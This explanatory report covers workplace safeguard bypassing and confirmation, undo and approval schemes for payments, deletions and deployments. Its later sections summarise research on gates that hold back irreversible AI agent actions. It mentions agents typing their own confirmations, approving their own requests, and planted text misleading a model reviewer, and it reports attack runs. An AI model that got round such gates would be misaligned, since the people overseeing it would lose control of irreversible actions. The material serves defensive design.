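Many carpenters still use contact triggers. Manufacturers began supplying sequential triggers after a voluntary standard changed in 2003, but Duke Health's *Safer Triggers and Training Decrease Nail Gun Injuries* notes that they still shipped the contact trigger in the same box. Between 2010 and 2013, about three quarters of the apprentices who built houses had access to a sequential trigger, but only a little over a third had to use one. One reason to prefer a contact trigger is that it allows bump firing, which is faster.

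*How much time is safety worth?* (Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues, 2008) measured the delay by having ten experienced carpenters each build two garden sheds, one with each trigger. Nailing took an average of 10 minutes longer with the sequential trigger, an increase of about 10%. A shed took almost 22 hours to build, so the delay was 0.77% of the total time. There was no significant difference in the number or placement of nails, and the time varied more between carpenters than between triggers. The delay could be a larger share of jobs that consist mostly of nailing, such as fixing panels to a roof.

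The slower pace also affects the safety comparison, because a building needs about the same number of nails with either trigger. At the apprentices' injury rates, a crew that nailed for 10,000 hours with contact triggers would have about 1.6 injuries. Driving the same nails with sequential triggers would take about 11,000 hours and lead to about 1.0 injury. The crew would therefore work roughly 1,700 extra hours for each injury it avoided, which is most of a year's full-time work for one person.

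This estimate is rough because it applies a delay measured with experienced carpenters to the injury rates of apprentices. It also leaves out injuries to co-workers. But it shows that the safer trigger slows work, even if the delay is under 1% of building time. That delay is harder to justify for preventing a minor puncture than for preventing a nail in the chest.

### The objection about strain

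A sequential trigger requires a separate squeeze for every nail, which led to concern about trigger finger, a tendon disorder. *Pneumatic Nail Guns* (Albers, Lowe and colleagues, 2015) traces the concern to a 1999 report from Washington State, which suggested that workers could move to contact triggers as they gained experience, to reduce the risk of strain. Ten years later, Oregon's workplace regulator recommended bump firing for rapid work on flat surfaces, partly to reduce this risk. In 2012, the defence in a lawsuit against the tool company Hitachi Koki used the 1999 report to justify contact triggers. Albers and colleagues found no evidence that sequential triggers cause more strain injuries.

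Apprentices surveyed from 2010 to 2013 were asked directly about strain, and only six reported a strain injury from the previous year, three with each type of trigger. The rates were 0.09 per 10,000 hours with contact triggers and 0.08 with sequential ones. Six cases are too few to show that the risks are equal, and the interval for sequential triggers runs from 0.02 to 0.23. But even if the true rate for sequential triggers were 0.23 and contact triggers caused no strain injuries, sequential triggers would add 0.23 strain injuries per 10,000 hours while preventing about 0.7 sudden ones.

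Strain injuries can take years to develop, so a survey of apprentices may miss some. However, 45% of the respondents had already worked in carpentry for more than four years.

A laboratory study also suggests that the strain is modest. In *Finger Tendon Travel Associated with Sequential Trigger Nail Gun Use*, Lowe, Albers and colleagues (2012) measured the finger movements of six volunteers with a sensor glove and estimated that the tendons of the index finger would slide less than 60 metres in a day with 1,700 trigger squeezes. This may be below the levels that earlier research linked to a high risk of injury, but no limits are well established, and none of the volunteers used nail guns for a living.

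### How often people disable safeguards

Some workers disable the safety tip on a nail gun so that it can fire without pressing against anything. In the review of serious accidents, the summaries clearly described a disabled safety device in 3.5% of cases, and the researchers thought it probable in another 5%. To estimate how much disabling the tip raises the risk, researchers would also need to know how many guns with disabled tips were used without an accident.

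Studies of factory machines give a better idea of how common bypassing is. For *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2006), a study for Germany's workplace accident insurers, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues collected 940 questionnaires from people who worked in or inspected metalworking firms. On average, respondents estimated that 37% of protective devices were out of action permanently or some of the time. The firms' own safety specialists put the share at just under a third. These figures are impressions, because the researchers judged it too costly to inspect every firm.

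DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation, ran a newer survey, *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*. Its 839 respondents, mostly safety professionals, answered between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that people bypassed safeguards on 27.2% of machines, including 10% where the bypass was permanent. This doesn't show a fall from the older figure of 37%, which was a share of devices in metalworking, not of machines in all industries. In woodworking and metalworking, the newer estimate is 39.6% of machines. DGUV recruited people through trade fairs, journals and social media, so those who already cared about the problem may have been more likely to answer.

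The number of people hurt as a result is harder to establish. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French organisation that follows workplace risks, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany to bypassed safeguards. In the DGUV survey, 25.7% of respondents said such an accident had happened at their company, but the question was only whether one had ever happened, so the figure can't be used to calculate a yearly total.

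People bypass some safeguards much more than others. In the DGUV survey, 45.4% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards, such as doors with interlocks. Only 14.9% said this of devices such as light barriers and two-hand controls, which DGUV says usually hinder work less. Bypassing was most common when workers were clearing faults, setting up machines or repairing them. Workers often need to watch the moving parts during these tasks, but a closed guard may block their view, and opening it may stop the machine.

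The older study also examined 202 bypassed machines in detail. The bypass took 12 minutes on average, and about three quarters of the cases required no special tool or key. One common method was to plug a spare actuator, the part normally fixed to the guard door, into the switch so the machine registered the door as closed. The European standard at the time, a predecessor of the ISO standard on interlocks, already required designs that people could not easily bypass by hand or with everyday objects. A 2005 draft amendment added spare actuators and common tools such as screwdrivers to the list of objects designers had to consider.

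Making safeguards harder to bypass does not remove workers' reasons for bypassing them. Where workers had bypassed safeguards for automatic operation or setup, about 30% to 40% of the machines offered no safe way to do the job with the safeguard working. In 19 of the 202 cases, the manufacturer's technicians had shown people how to bypass the safeguard. DGUV notes that manufacturers and employers now also have a duty to prevent incentives for bypassing.

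Operators also rated the danger from the bypass lower than inspectors and safety specialists did, at an average of 2.53 compared with 4.23 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high). Apfeld and colleagues explain that people who repeatedly take a risk without getting hurt come to regard it as harmless. A bypass brings an immediate benefit and rarely leads to an accident, and the same is true of switching off an agent's confirmation prompts.

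Management may influence whether workers bypass safeguards. Where superiors tolerated bypassing, DGUV's respondents estimated that it affected 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. In those workplaces, 36.8% of respondents reported that bypassing had caused an accident, compared with 17.9% elsewhere. But each respondent answered all of these questions, and some may have learned that a manager knew about a bypass only because an accident had exposed it.

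Many bypasses also last longer than the task that led to them. In 69% of the cases where workers bypassed a safeguard for a particular task, they left it bypassed when the machine returned to automatic operation. Respondents thought workers could have restored the safeguard quickly in 90% of cases, but nothing on the machine made them do so.

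## Confirmation schemes for payments, deletions and deployments

Software can require almost anything before it sends a payment or deletes a volume, whereas a press or a nail gun can sense only a few physical conditions. A person may have to click a button, type a name, wait until the next day or get a colleague's approval. Designers have criticised the simplest of these, a click on "OK", more than the others.

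### Confirming the action without checking its object

Norman uses a joke to explain the weakness of confirmation prompts. Someone tells a computer to delete "my most important file". The computer asks whether they want to delete it and then whether they are certain. They answer yes both times and realise what they have done only when the file has gone. The prompt gave the file's name, but the person ignored it. According to Norman, the question comes just after people have asked for the action, when they are sure they want it, and they think about the action rather than the object it will affect.

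Two further examples show why the same prompt can succeed or fail. In one, Norman means to type a capital W but presses the shortcut that closes the window. He isn't expecting a dialog box, and the surprise makes him cancel. In the other, he means to close a window of temporary notes without saving, but a different window is active. He expects the dialog box, so he confirms without reading it and loses the work in that window.

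An agent's user often expects a confirmation request, which makes an error in it easier to miss. Suppose a user tells an agent to clear out old test volumes, and the agent asks permission to delete six. The user could easily miss a production volume among them. Similar names make it easier for the agent to pick the wrong object, which MIT CSAIL's *Lecture 7 Safety* calls a description slip, and harder for the user to notice the error in the prompt.

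Norman recommends displaying the action and its object prominently, for example by enlarging the object or changing its colour. Smashing Magazine's *How To Manage Dangerous Actions In User Interfaces* (2024) similarly suggests naming the project, the user or the sum of money in the title rather than asking "Are you sure?", since people rarely have doubts at that point.

Software can also check whether a request is plausible. In Norman's example, someone who wants to send $1,000 to Korea types the amount in won, about 1,000,000, into the dollar field. A bank that compares the sum with the customer's usual payments can question it even if the customer never rereads the number.

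Platt, in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, argues that confirmation prompts shouldn't exist. He has never seen anyone read one and click "No", and he blames overuse, which leads people to click through automatically. His evidence is one programmer's recollection, and a prompt does help in cases like Norman's unintended shortcut, but his argument fits prompts that appear many times a day.

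### Clicking, typing and waiting

One-click approval requires the least effort from the approver. *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents*, an Amazon Web Services guide, describes an employee asking an agent for three days off. A box shows the request, with buttons to confirm or reject it. An employee who reads the box can catch a wrong date or a request they never meant to send.

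The guide also describes an editable form, which lets an employee who notices that the leave starts on a Sunday change the date before submitting the request. A form takes more work to build, and the program that receives it has to check the edited values again. The agent may have confirmed that three days fit within the employee's balance, but if the employee changes 3 to 100, the program has to refuse the request.

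Typing a word to confirm an action takes more effort than clicking "OK", and an unusual response like this can interrupt the habit of clicking. *Confirmation dialog*, a guide for interface designers, gives the example of Mailchimp, a mailing service that makes users type a word before they delete a mailing list. The guide advises saving unusual responses for rare and dangerous actions, because people can get used to typing too.

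How well a typed confirmation works also depends on what the person has to type. Typing a fixed word such as "DELETE" only repeats the action, which the person was already sure about. Typing the target's name draws attention to the target, but the person can copy a name shown in the prompt without checking that it is the right one. A designer could leave the name out of the prompt so that the person has to look it up in the work order. None of this helps if the agent can fill in the box, since it will type the name of whatever it has decided to delete.

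An enforced wait takes no effort, and its length determines which errors it can catch. A few seconds may stop a reflexive click, and researchers have tested both waiting and typing for this purpose. A wait of several hours may also expose a mistake. Norman observes that once people have misjudged a situation, they interpret all later information in light of that error, and that a few hours' break can be enough for them to see it afresh. But a wait doesn't force people to reconsider, and someone who schedules a deletion for tomorrow may not think about it again.

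The EU plans to require a wait of this length in banking. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) describes new payment rules under which, by default, a higher spending limit takes effect four hours after a customer requests it by phone or in an app. A fraudster who talks someone into raising the limit can't empty the account during the same call. Customers may shorten the delay or switch it off, but that change takes effect only after the existing delay, so the fraudster can't ask them to remove it first.

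### Undo and its limits

Many designers prefer to let people act immediately and undo mistakes afterward. List Apart's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo* argues that software should offer undo instead of a warning because people form habits and will always make some errors. In UXmatters' *Are You Sure Versus Undo* (2020), a designer recalls building guards against accidental deletions from a list. The design looked good in meetings, and people liked it when asked, but some users still deleted items by accident and others failed to complete deletions they wanted. The designer eventually turned to undo.

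Undo lets people correct an error after it happens, which is useful because many mistakes become obvious only from their results. It also interrupts people less. If someone deletes 1,000 files a year, ten of them by mistake, a confirmation prompt would interrupt all 1,000 deletions, while undo takes effort only for the ten, provided they notice the mistakes in time.

Norman calls undo perhaps the most powerful tool for limiting the impact of errors, but he accepts that it isn't always possible and sometimes works only immediately after the action. Gmail offers undo for both deleting and sending an email. The user can recover a deleted email because it still exists. Matuschak, in *Prefer undo to confirmation steps*, points out that the undo for sending works by holding the email back for several seconds. After that, the email goes to the recipient and the user can no longer undo sending it.

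A cancel window lets an action go ahead unless somebody stops it, whereas a confirmation prompt blocks the action until somebody agrees. A cancel window therefore gives no protection when nobody is watching, for instance when an agent sends emails at three in the morning.

Payments used to take time to settle, which left an informal window to cancel them. EUbusiness' *Settlement in Seconds, Risk in Real Time* (2026) warns that a business can't recall on Monday money it paid out in ten seconds on Sunday, and that controls that relied on the delay stop working.

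A refund can compensate the victim, but it doesn't reverse the payment. The Court of Justice's *Payment services* (2026) summarises a judgment of 15 October about a Polish bank customer who entered her login details on a fake bank website. A thief used them to transfer about €700. The court held that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, even if it believes the customer was grossly negligent, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud. The bank may later try to recover the money from a negligent customer, but the thief still has the €700, and the bank or the customer bears the loss.

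Designers therefore have good reason to keep prompts for actions that can't be undone and to rely on undo for the rest.

### Other people, other channels and automated reviewers

*Confirmation dialog* credits Norman with the idea that a different user should confirm the most dangerous actions. A second person may not share the requester's false beliefs, so they can catch a wrong plan as well as a slip, but they need evidence of their own. If a colleague says, "I'm deleting the old test volume, can you approve it?", the second person may check only that the command deletes a volume.

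Extra reviewers can also make everyone less careful. Norman imagines someone checking fifty gauges who knows that two people have already checked them and others will check them later. That person may relax, and if everyone does, adding checks can increase the chance of error. For checklists, he recommends that two people work together, one reading each item aloud and the other carrying it out. This takes two people's time, and hospitals have tested whether such double checks are worth the time.

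The second person may also be unavailable. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises developers to set a time limit on approval requests, pass unanswered ones to someone else and normally block the action if nobody responds.

Approval over a separate channel sends the request to a device or program meant to be outside the agent's control, such as an app on the approver's phone. It prevents the agent from approving its own requests, and it can reveal that a hacked computer is displaying one payment and sending another. It doesn't correct an approver's false belief, because they will still hold it when they check the phone. It also protects less if the agent can operate the phone.

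A person can also approve a whole plan at once. Reading forty steps together may reveal that step 12 deletes data needed in step 30, which would be hard to see in forty separate prompts. However, people may skim a long plan, and their approval provides little protection if the agent can change the plan afterwards.

Some systems let a person approve a type of action once and then allow every later action that matches. AWS advises limiting each such permission to a specific command, set of parameters or resource. It warns that permitting all operations of one type effectively removes human oversight of them.

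An automated reviewer can check every request at any hour without getting tired, and companies have measured how often such reviewers err. It uses computing time, blocks some harmless actions, and can make the same errors as the agent, particularly if the two are similar models. AWS recommends using fixed rules for the final decision on how risky a request is, because text planted by an attacker could lead a model to rate the risk as low. Its suggested baseline lets agents read data freely, requires one person to approve low-risk changes, and sets stricter conditions for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

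With any of these schemes, the quality of an approval depends on the description the approver sees. AWS warns that review becomes a formality if people see only the proposed action, and it recommends including the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences. But the agent's reasoning can mislead a person, just as it could mislead Anthropic's automated reviewer if that reviewer received it. Taking the key facts from the system that holds the target is safer, because that system can report whose data is on a volume and when a program last wrote to it, independently of the agent.

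### A payment tied to its amount and payee

Online payments in the EU already have a form of binding called dynamic linking. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out the rule. If a customer pays a supplier €500, it works as follows:

1. The bank shows the customer the amount and the payee.
2. The customer proves their identity in at least two different ways, for example with a password and a phone.
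3. This produces a code that is specific to €500 and to this supplier.
4. The bank accepts the code once, and only for that amount and payee. Any change to either makes it invalid.

If malware changes the payee after the customer approves, the code no longer matches and the payment fails. The bank must also protect the information on the customer's screen, because a correct code does not protect a customer who saw a false payee. A breach of one proof of identity must not compromise the other, so the bank needs extra safeguards when a customer uses both on one phone.

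Dynamic linking doesn't help a customer who has received a fake invoice, because the code matches the €500 payment the customer approved to the fraudster's account. To catch this, the bank has to compare the payee with a separate record. According to The Portugal Brief, euro area banks have had to check since October 2025 whether the payee's name matches the account number before sending a euro transfer, and the new rules extend the check to all credit transfers. Under the rules described in the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, the bank will have to refuse the payment and inform the payer if the name and account number don't match. A criminal whose account is in a believable name could still pass the check.

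Banks may skip the two proofs of identity for some payments, including those to someone on the customer's list of trusted payees, later payments in a series with the same amount and payee, and transfers that the bank's monitoring rates as low-risk. Payments of up to €30 can also qualify, within limits on their running total or number. Adding someone to the trusted list requires both proofs, and the customer's attention matters most at that moment because an error can affect every later payment to that person.

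Approving a batch under this rule is close to approving a whole plan. The code must be specific to the total amount and to the payees. Someone asked the EBA, the EU's banking regulator, how this could work for a file with thousands of account numbers. As worded, the rule wouldn't catch somebody swapping the amounts for two employees in a payroll file, because the total and the list of payees would stay the same.

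The new rules are not yet law. Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council, which represents the EU's governments, adopted them on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. A committee of the European Parliament approved them on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December. Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, and the wider name check will apply after 27 months.

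### A payment made by an agent

When an agent does the shopping, it chooses the items and assembles the order, so the customer may never enter an amount or a payee. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with mandates, which are digitally signed authorisations. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*, the specification of version 0.2, describes two modes. If the user is present, a purchase takes these steps:

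1. The merchant signs a record of the checkout and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent passes the details to a "Trusted Surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code and not on a language model.
3. The user sees the finished checkout and signs two mandates. The Checkout Mandate is for the merchant, and the Payment Mandate is for the companies that handle the payment.
4. Each mandate contains a hash of the merchant's record, a kind of fingerprint computed from its contents. If anyone changes the price, the fingerprint no longer matches.
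5. The merchant and the payment companies check their mandates and return receipts.

The specification requires ordinary code to run these checks too, because "the Agent itself is a potential attacker". The agent can still put the wrong item in the basket, but it can't alter the order unnoticed once the user has signed.

If the user is absent, they sign "open" mandates in advance. According to Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, these contain the user's goals and limits, such as a budget and the allowed means of payment. When the agent later finds a purchase, it signs the "closed" mandates with its own key, and the merchant and payment companies check that the purchase stays within the limits. This binding is much looser, because if the user signs for running shoes under €100, a €99 pair in the wrong size would pass the check unless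 size was one of the limits.

The specification recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. It also forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, so that it can't use the same permission for several purchases. This rule relies on the agent to comply, though AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker, so it works as an interlock only if another party records used mandates and refuses repeats. One company may also fill several or all of the protocol's roles, which makes the checks between them less independent than they look.

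AP2 is still at an early stage. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a working group on agents and plans for payment specifications based on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. The alliance says that Google has donated AP2 to it and that version 0.2 added purchases without the user present. Lumar's *AP2*, a page its publisher last checked in July, describes adoption as "early pilots". AP2's design is therefore much better documented than its effect on wrong purchases.

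### A deletion that takes effect later

Deletion is easier to make reversible than payment, because the company that stores the data can keep it for a while. Suppose an agent asks a hosting company to delete a customer's storage volume. A cautious design could combine several schemes:

1. The hosting company's server looks up the volume and shows a person its name, its owner and the time of the last change.
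2. The person types the name of the volume that the work order lists. The server refuses the request if the names differ.
3. The server disconnects the volume, so programs can no longer use it, but the data stays on the disk.
4. A retention period begins, during which the owner can reconnect the volume.
5. When the period ends, the server erases the data.

Disconnecting the volume at once means that a wrong deletion causes an outage, but the outage also alerts people to the error. If the volume kept working until the server erased it, the owner might notice the mistake only after the data was gone. The Trash folder on a personal computer works similarly. Norman notes that a "deleted" file moves out of sight, but the person can still retrieve it from the folder.

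The retention period has to be longer than the time people need to notice a loss. Railway's 48 hours would probably be enough for a busy production database like the one PocketOS lost, but might not be enough for an office system that an agent deletes at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody opens until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. Records that a company uses once a year would need far longer. Longer retention takes up more storage and is a drawback when the purpose of a deletion is to get rid of sensitive data quickly.

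Retention also fails if the agent can empty the trash or set the retention period to zero. One solution, based on the EU's approach to spending limits, is to make any reduction in the period wait until the old period has run out. If an agent shortened a seven-day period, the change would take effect seven days later.

### A deployment that matches its review

A deployment puts new software or settings into a live system. An agent that has written a change to a company's billing service, for example, first opens a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can read before the change joins the main version of the code. *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira*, a guide from Atlassian, which sells the work-tracking software Jira, recommends such a review for everything an agent ships and a separate approval for changes that are hard to undo. In Jira, a release can't leave the approval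 stage until a named person signs off, and the system records who decided and when.

A reviewer who reads only the code may not see what it will do to the live system. For example, a one-line change to a database's settings can cause a tool to delete the database and create a new, empty one. Tools such as Terraform, which manages servers and databases from written descriptions, can therefore produce a plan that lists everything they would create, change or destroy. The reviewer reads this plan, which Terraform can save to a file and later carry out exactly as written.

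If Terraform worked out a new plan after the approval, a reviewer who approved two small changes could also get a deleted database. The saved plan file prevents this by tying the approval to particular steps. Terraform also rejects a saved plan if its record of the system has changed since the plan was made. It may not detect a change that somebody made by hand, because that change isn't in the record.

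The last step is a staged release. The team might give the new version to 1% of its 200,000 customers, watch for errors, and then extend it to 10% and then to everyone. If the new billing code overcharges people, the first stage exposes about 2,000 customers instead of 200,000, and the team can return to the old version. A staged release catches errors that no reviewer foresaw, but only if they show up quickly in something the team measures.

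A staged rollout doesn't limit the harm when all customers share the component that changes. If the new version deletes a column from a shared database, everyone loses that data at once, and bringing back the old code doesn't restore it. A safer order is to release code that no longer uses the column, wait until it has run for everyone, and then delete the column as a separate action with its own approval.

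Atlassian warns that too many of these gates leave agents idle and lead people to approve without reading. It also points out that a count of approvals shows only that a person was present, not that they caught anything. When a team can't review everything, Atlassian suggests auditing a sample of the finished work. That suits changes the team can reverse, but it comes too late to prevent an irreversible one, such as deleting a column.

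### The schemes side by side

Two schemes are worth combining if they fail for different reasons. Requiring a person to type the name of the item they are deleting works well with a retention period, because someone who confidently types the wrong name can still recover the data the next day. An "OK" button after the typed name adds little, because both steps rely on the person's belief that they have chosen the right item.

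| Scheme | What the approver does | Errors it should catch | How it fails | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-click approval | Reads a prompt and clicks | Slips, requests nobody meant to make | People click without reading | A second or two, at every prompt |
| Typing the target's name | Finds and types the name | Slips, similar-looking targets | People copy the name, or the agent types it | Several seconds, so only for rare actions |
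| Enforced wait | Waits, and ideally looks again | Hasty decisions, pressure from a fraudster | Nobody reconsiders | Delays every legitimate action |
| Cancel window | Watches and stops the action if needed | Errors noticed within the window | Nobody is watching | A short delay |
| Undo | Notices the error and reverses it | Slips and mistakes with visible results | The effect has already spread, or the period has ended | Storage, and data that stays longer |
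| Second person | Checks the target against their own evidence | Slips and mistakes by the first person | Relies on the first person's description or care | Two people's time, waiting |
| Separate channel | Reads and approves on another device | Tampering, an agent approving itself | The approver has the same false belief | A second device, some delay |
| Whole plan | Reads all the steps before any of them run | Steps that conflict or are unnecessary | The plan is too long, or changes after approval | One long review |
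| Automated reviewer | Nothing, unless the reviewer passes on a request | Actions that break a rule or exceed what the user asked for | Shares the agent's errors, or believes planted text | Computing time, false alarms |

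## Tests of software that holds back irreversible actions

A person can't check every tool call, so designers also build gates that hold an action until software has verified certain facts. The gate must first identify which actions are irreversible.

### Deciding which actions to hold

Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes, R0 to R4. R0 covers tools that only read. R1 actions can be undone exactly, and R2 actions can be undone except for a small difference that the person responsible accepts. For example, creating and then deleting a table in the database program SQLite can leave an empty internal table behind. R3 is the default for tools that the supplier labels as destructive but that work only inside a closed system. R4 includes sending content to outsiders, and the software also assigns R4 to any call it doesn't recognise. By default, the gate requests approval for R2 and above.

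A tool's class can depend on the details of the call. A database tool that accepts any command needs a high class, but a rule can lower it for simple queries. The rule has to define those queries narrowly, because a query that begins with SELECT, the SQL keyword for reading data, can still call a function that changes something.

People disagree about these classes. One of the two authors, with help from an AI model, rated 148 tools that already had a draft class. The ratings matched the draft for 75 and were more cautious for 67.

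Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted the points where different gates would have requested approval. In 29 of the runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible.

| What the gate holds | Attack actions held, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Only high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
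| Every action that changes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| Actions in R2 to R4, with session tracking | 29 | 1,904 |

Session tracking accounts for the 11 extra attacks the gate held. Once an agent has read data, the gate treats a later web request as R4, because the request could send that data out. When the researchers treated web requests as ordinary reading, the gate held only 18 attacks, the same number as a gate that holds every change. Both gates would have interrupted people about 1.6 times per harmless run.

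Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes. They call an action idempotent if it changes nothing, such as reading a file, and reversible if another action undoes it exactly. A compensable action has no exact undo, but a further action can make the result acceptable, as when a traveller cancels a ticket and pays a fee. All other actions are irreversible. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi put messages to outsiders in R4. A correction may be enough if the email gave the wrong meeting time, but not if it leaked a password.

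They also define a reversibility ratio for a task:

ρ = number of idempotent and reversible tools ÷ number of all tools

If eight of an agent's ten tools are in these two classes, ρ is 0.8. Zhai and colleagues conclude that we should expect at least 1 − ρ of the agent's actions, here 20%, to cause an unavoidable loss if the user changes the request. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent with one irreversible tool might never call it or might call it at every step.

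A graded score can distinguish an undo that loses little from one that loses a lot. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that searches for a sequence of tool calls that would reverse a proposed action. The gate scores each undo step from 0 to 1, using weights that a person set in advance. An exact undo scores w, the person's confidence in it. Compensation scores w × (1 − loss), and a step with no remedy scores 0. The sequence's score is that of its lowest-scoring step, and the gate blocks the action if this is below 0.80.

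Suppose an agent wants to book a flight that the customer can cancel for a fee. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.3, the score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.665, so the gate blocks the booking. When an undo takes several steps, the gate uses the lowest step score because an average could hide a hard step among easy ones. For example, three steps that score 0.95, 0.95 and 0 average 0.63, even though nobody can complete the undo.

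Kang and colleagues tested a gate that holds back irreversible actions, using six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The gate raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On airline tasks, four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two strongest got worse, and one of them fell from 0.66 to 0.54. On shop tasks, another model fell from 0.46 to 0.21. Customers who ask for an irreversible action usually want it, and a gate based only on reversibility blocks it anyway. The task score doesn't measure how much harm the gate prevented.

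### Holding an action until the whole task succeeds

A gate can delay an irreversible action instead of refusing it. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, place an adapter, a small piece of software, between the agent and each tool. In their example, an agent books a holiday and emails a confirmation:

1. The agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car. The adapters let these calls run at once and record how to cancel them.
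2. The agent requests the email. The adapter keeps it and replies that the email is in a queue.
3. When every call has returned, the software that runs the agent closes the list, and no further action can join it.
4. Atomix waits until no earlier work on the same bookings is unfinished. It also checks that nothing the agent read has changed.
5. If everything is in order, Atomix sends the email. If the flight reservation has failed, it discards the email and cancels the other reservations.

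The software can hold a bank transfer in the same way. But the agent doesn't see the result of an action while it is held. If its next step needs the receipt from a payment, the developer has to split the task in two, and the payment then goes out before anyone knows whether the second half will succeed.

Mohammadi and colleagues had each system handle 500 valid emails and 500 that it should hold back because the task had failed. The failures had five causes, with 100 trials each: a tool error, a timeout, outdated information, a veto by a final check, and an alternative plan that the system had abandoned.

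| System | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 | Valid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 500 | 500 |
| Compensation after a failure | 400 | 500 |
| Atomix, with email in the wrong class | 300 | 500 |
| Return to a saved point and try again | 200 | 500 |
| Atomix | 0 | 500 |
| Try, confirm or cancel | 0 | 500 |
| Locks, a log and rollback | 0 | 500 |

Compensation did badly because it starts only after the agent has sent the email. Returning to a saved point restored the agent's own record, but the agent then sent the email again.

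Compensation's 80% leak rate depends on the mix of failures tested. It leaked every email after four of the five causes and none after a veto, and each cause was tested equally often. Its leak rate would be much lower in a system where most failures were vetoes. Atomix leaked no emails after any of the causes, so its rate of zero doesn't depend on the mix, although with 500 trials the true rate could still be as high as 0.74%.

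Two older methods also leaked nothing after the researchers wrote special code for the email tool. They estimate that "try, confirm or cancel" takes about 50 lines of code per tool and locks with rollback about 30, compared with 17 for an Atomix adapter. The case for Atomix over these methods is therefore mainly that it needs less code.

Atomix relies on correct descriptions of each tool. In a separate test with deliberate errors in these descriptions, putting an action in the wrong class let 17 irreversible actions escape in 200 trials. Describing too narrowly what a tool affects led to 66 conflicts in 200 trials. Atomix also doesn't check whether an action makes sense. It released all 22 invalid actions in one test, and none after the researchers added a check for that kind of error.

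Tasks with two irreversible actions are a harder problem. If an agent has to pay a supplier and email a customer, Atomix releases one action after the other, so one may succeed and the other fail. Only the bank and the email provider could prevent this, by offering a way to prepare both actions and complete them together.

### Preparing the undo before the action

Compensation works better when planned before the action. Once an agent has deleted a database, for example, nothing is left to rebuild it from. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides each tool that changes something into three segments. "Prepare" saves whatever an undo will need, such as a copy of the database. "Exec" carries out the deletion. "Reverse" is a script that can restore the database from the copy.

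CoAgent is meant for several agents working on the same system at once. It gives them a fixed order at the start and lets them all proceed. If an agent later in the order has acted too early, CoAgent reverses that agent's change, applies the earlier agent's change and then redoes the later agent's change.

Some tools, such as those that send external mail or make payments, can't have a "reverse" segment. Developers mark them as unrecoverable, and CoAgent refuses calls to them until every agent earlier in the order has finished. Suppose one agent is correcting the prices on an invoice and a later one needs to email it. The second agent can't send the email until the first has finished, but it can do its other work in the meantime.

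Lyu and colleagues tested ten pairs of tasks they had designed to interfere with each other. In one pair, an agent repaired services running a faulty version of some software while another agent copied that version into a new service. Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. With CoAgent, the success rate was about 5% below that of agents working one after another, and the tasks finished 1.4 times as fast. In the trials that failed with CoAgent, an agent was notified of a change and wrongly decided that it didn't matter.

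In a longer test on 71 maintenance tasks, CoAgent built 12 tools that could change the system, and all 12 had a working reverse, so the test provides no evidence about the rule for irreversible tools. CoAgent also deletes its saved copies when an agent's session commits, so a person who notices a wrong deletion the next morning can't use them to recover the data. Recovery at that point requires a retention period like the one in the deletion design described earlier.

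An agent can also take an irreversible action because of a false note in its memory. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up order 841 and notes that the customer is due a refund. The paper's software blocks the refund until the note has passed checks on its source, its date and any conflict with other notes. If the note later turns out to be wrong, the software withdraws everything derived from it, marks reversible actions for compensation and records a completed refund as a leak.

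MemTX was the only one of nine methods that led to no harmful action with any of the five models tested. But its gate is crude, because an unconfirmed note about a different order can also block the refund. A stricter version for external actions requires at least one fully checked note, but not necessarily the one the refund depends on. The main tests with language models didn't use this version.

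### How an approval goes stale

An approval that was correct when given can be wrong by the time the action runs. A manager might approve a refund, then withdraw the approval while the agent is still preparing the request. A colleague might refund the customer first, or the agent might change the amount.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collected 17 security advisories for three agent products. These are public notices of flaws that the developers had since fixed. In five cases, something changed after the approval. For example, a user of the agent OpenClaw could approve a script, and the agent would still run it after someone had rewritten its contents. In the other 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent did, even though nothing had changed. The coding tool Cursor showed users a command without some of its arguments, and OpenClaw could run a command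 in a different folder from the one the user had approved. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection doesn't show how common the problem is across products.

Two widely used toolkits for building agents, LangChain and OpenHands, also run an approved call without checking the approval again. Electrical substations that use select-before-operate limit this risk by setting a timer and matching each command to its selection. But the timer doesn't help if someone withdraws the approval before time runs out.

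### One refund, check by check

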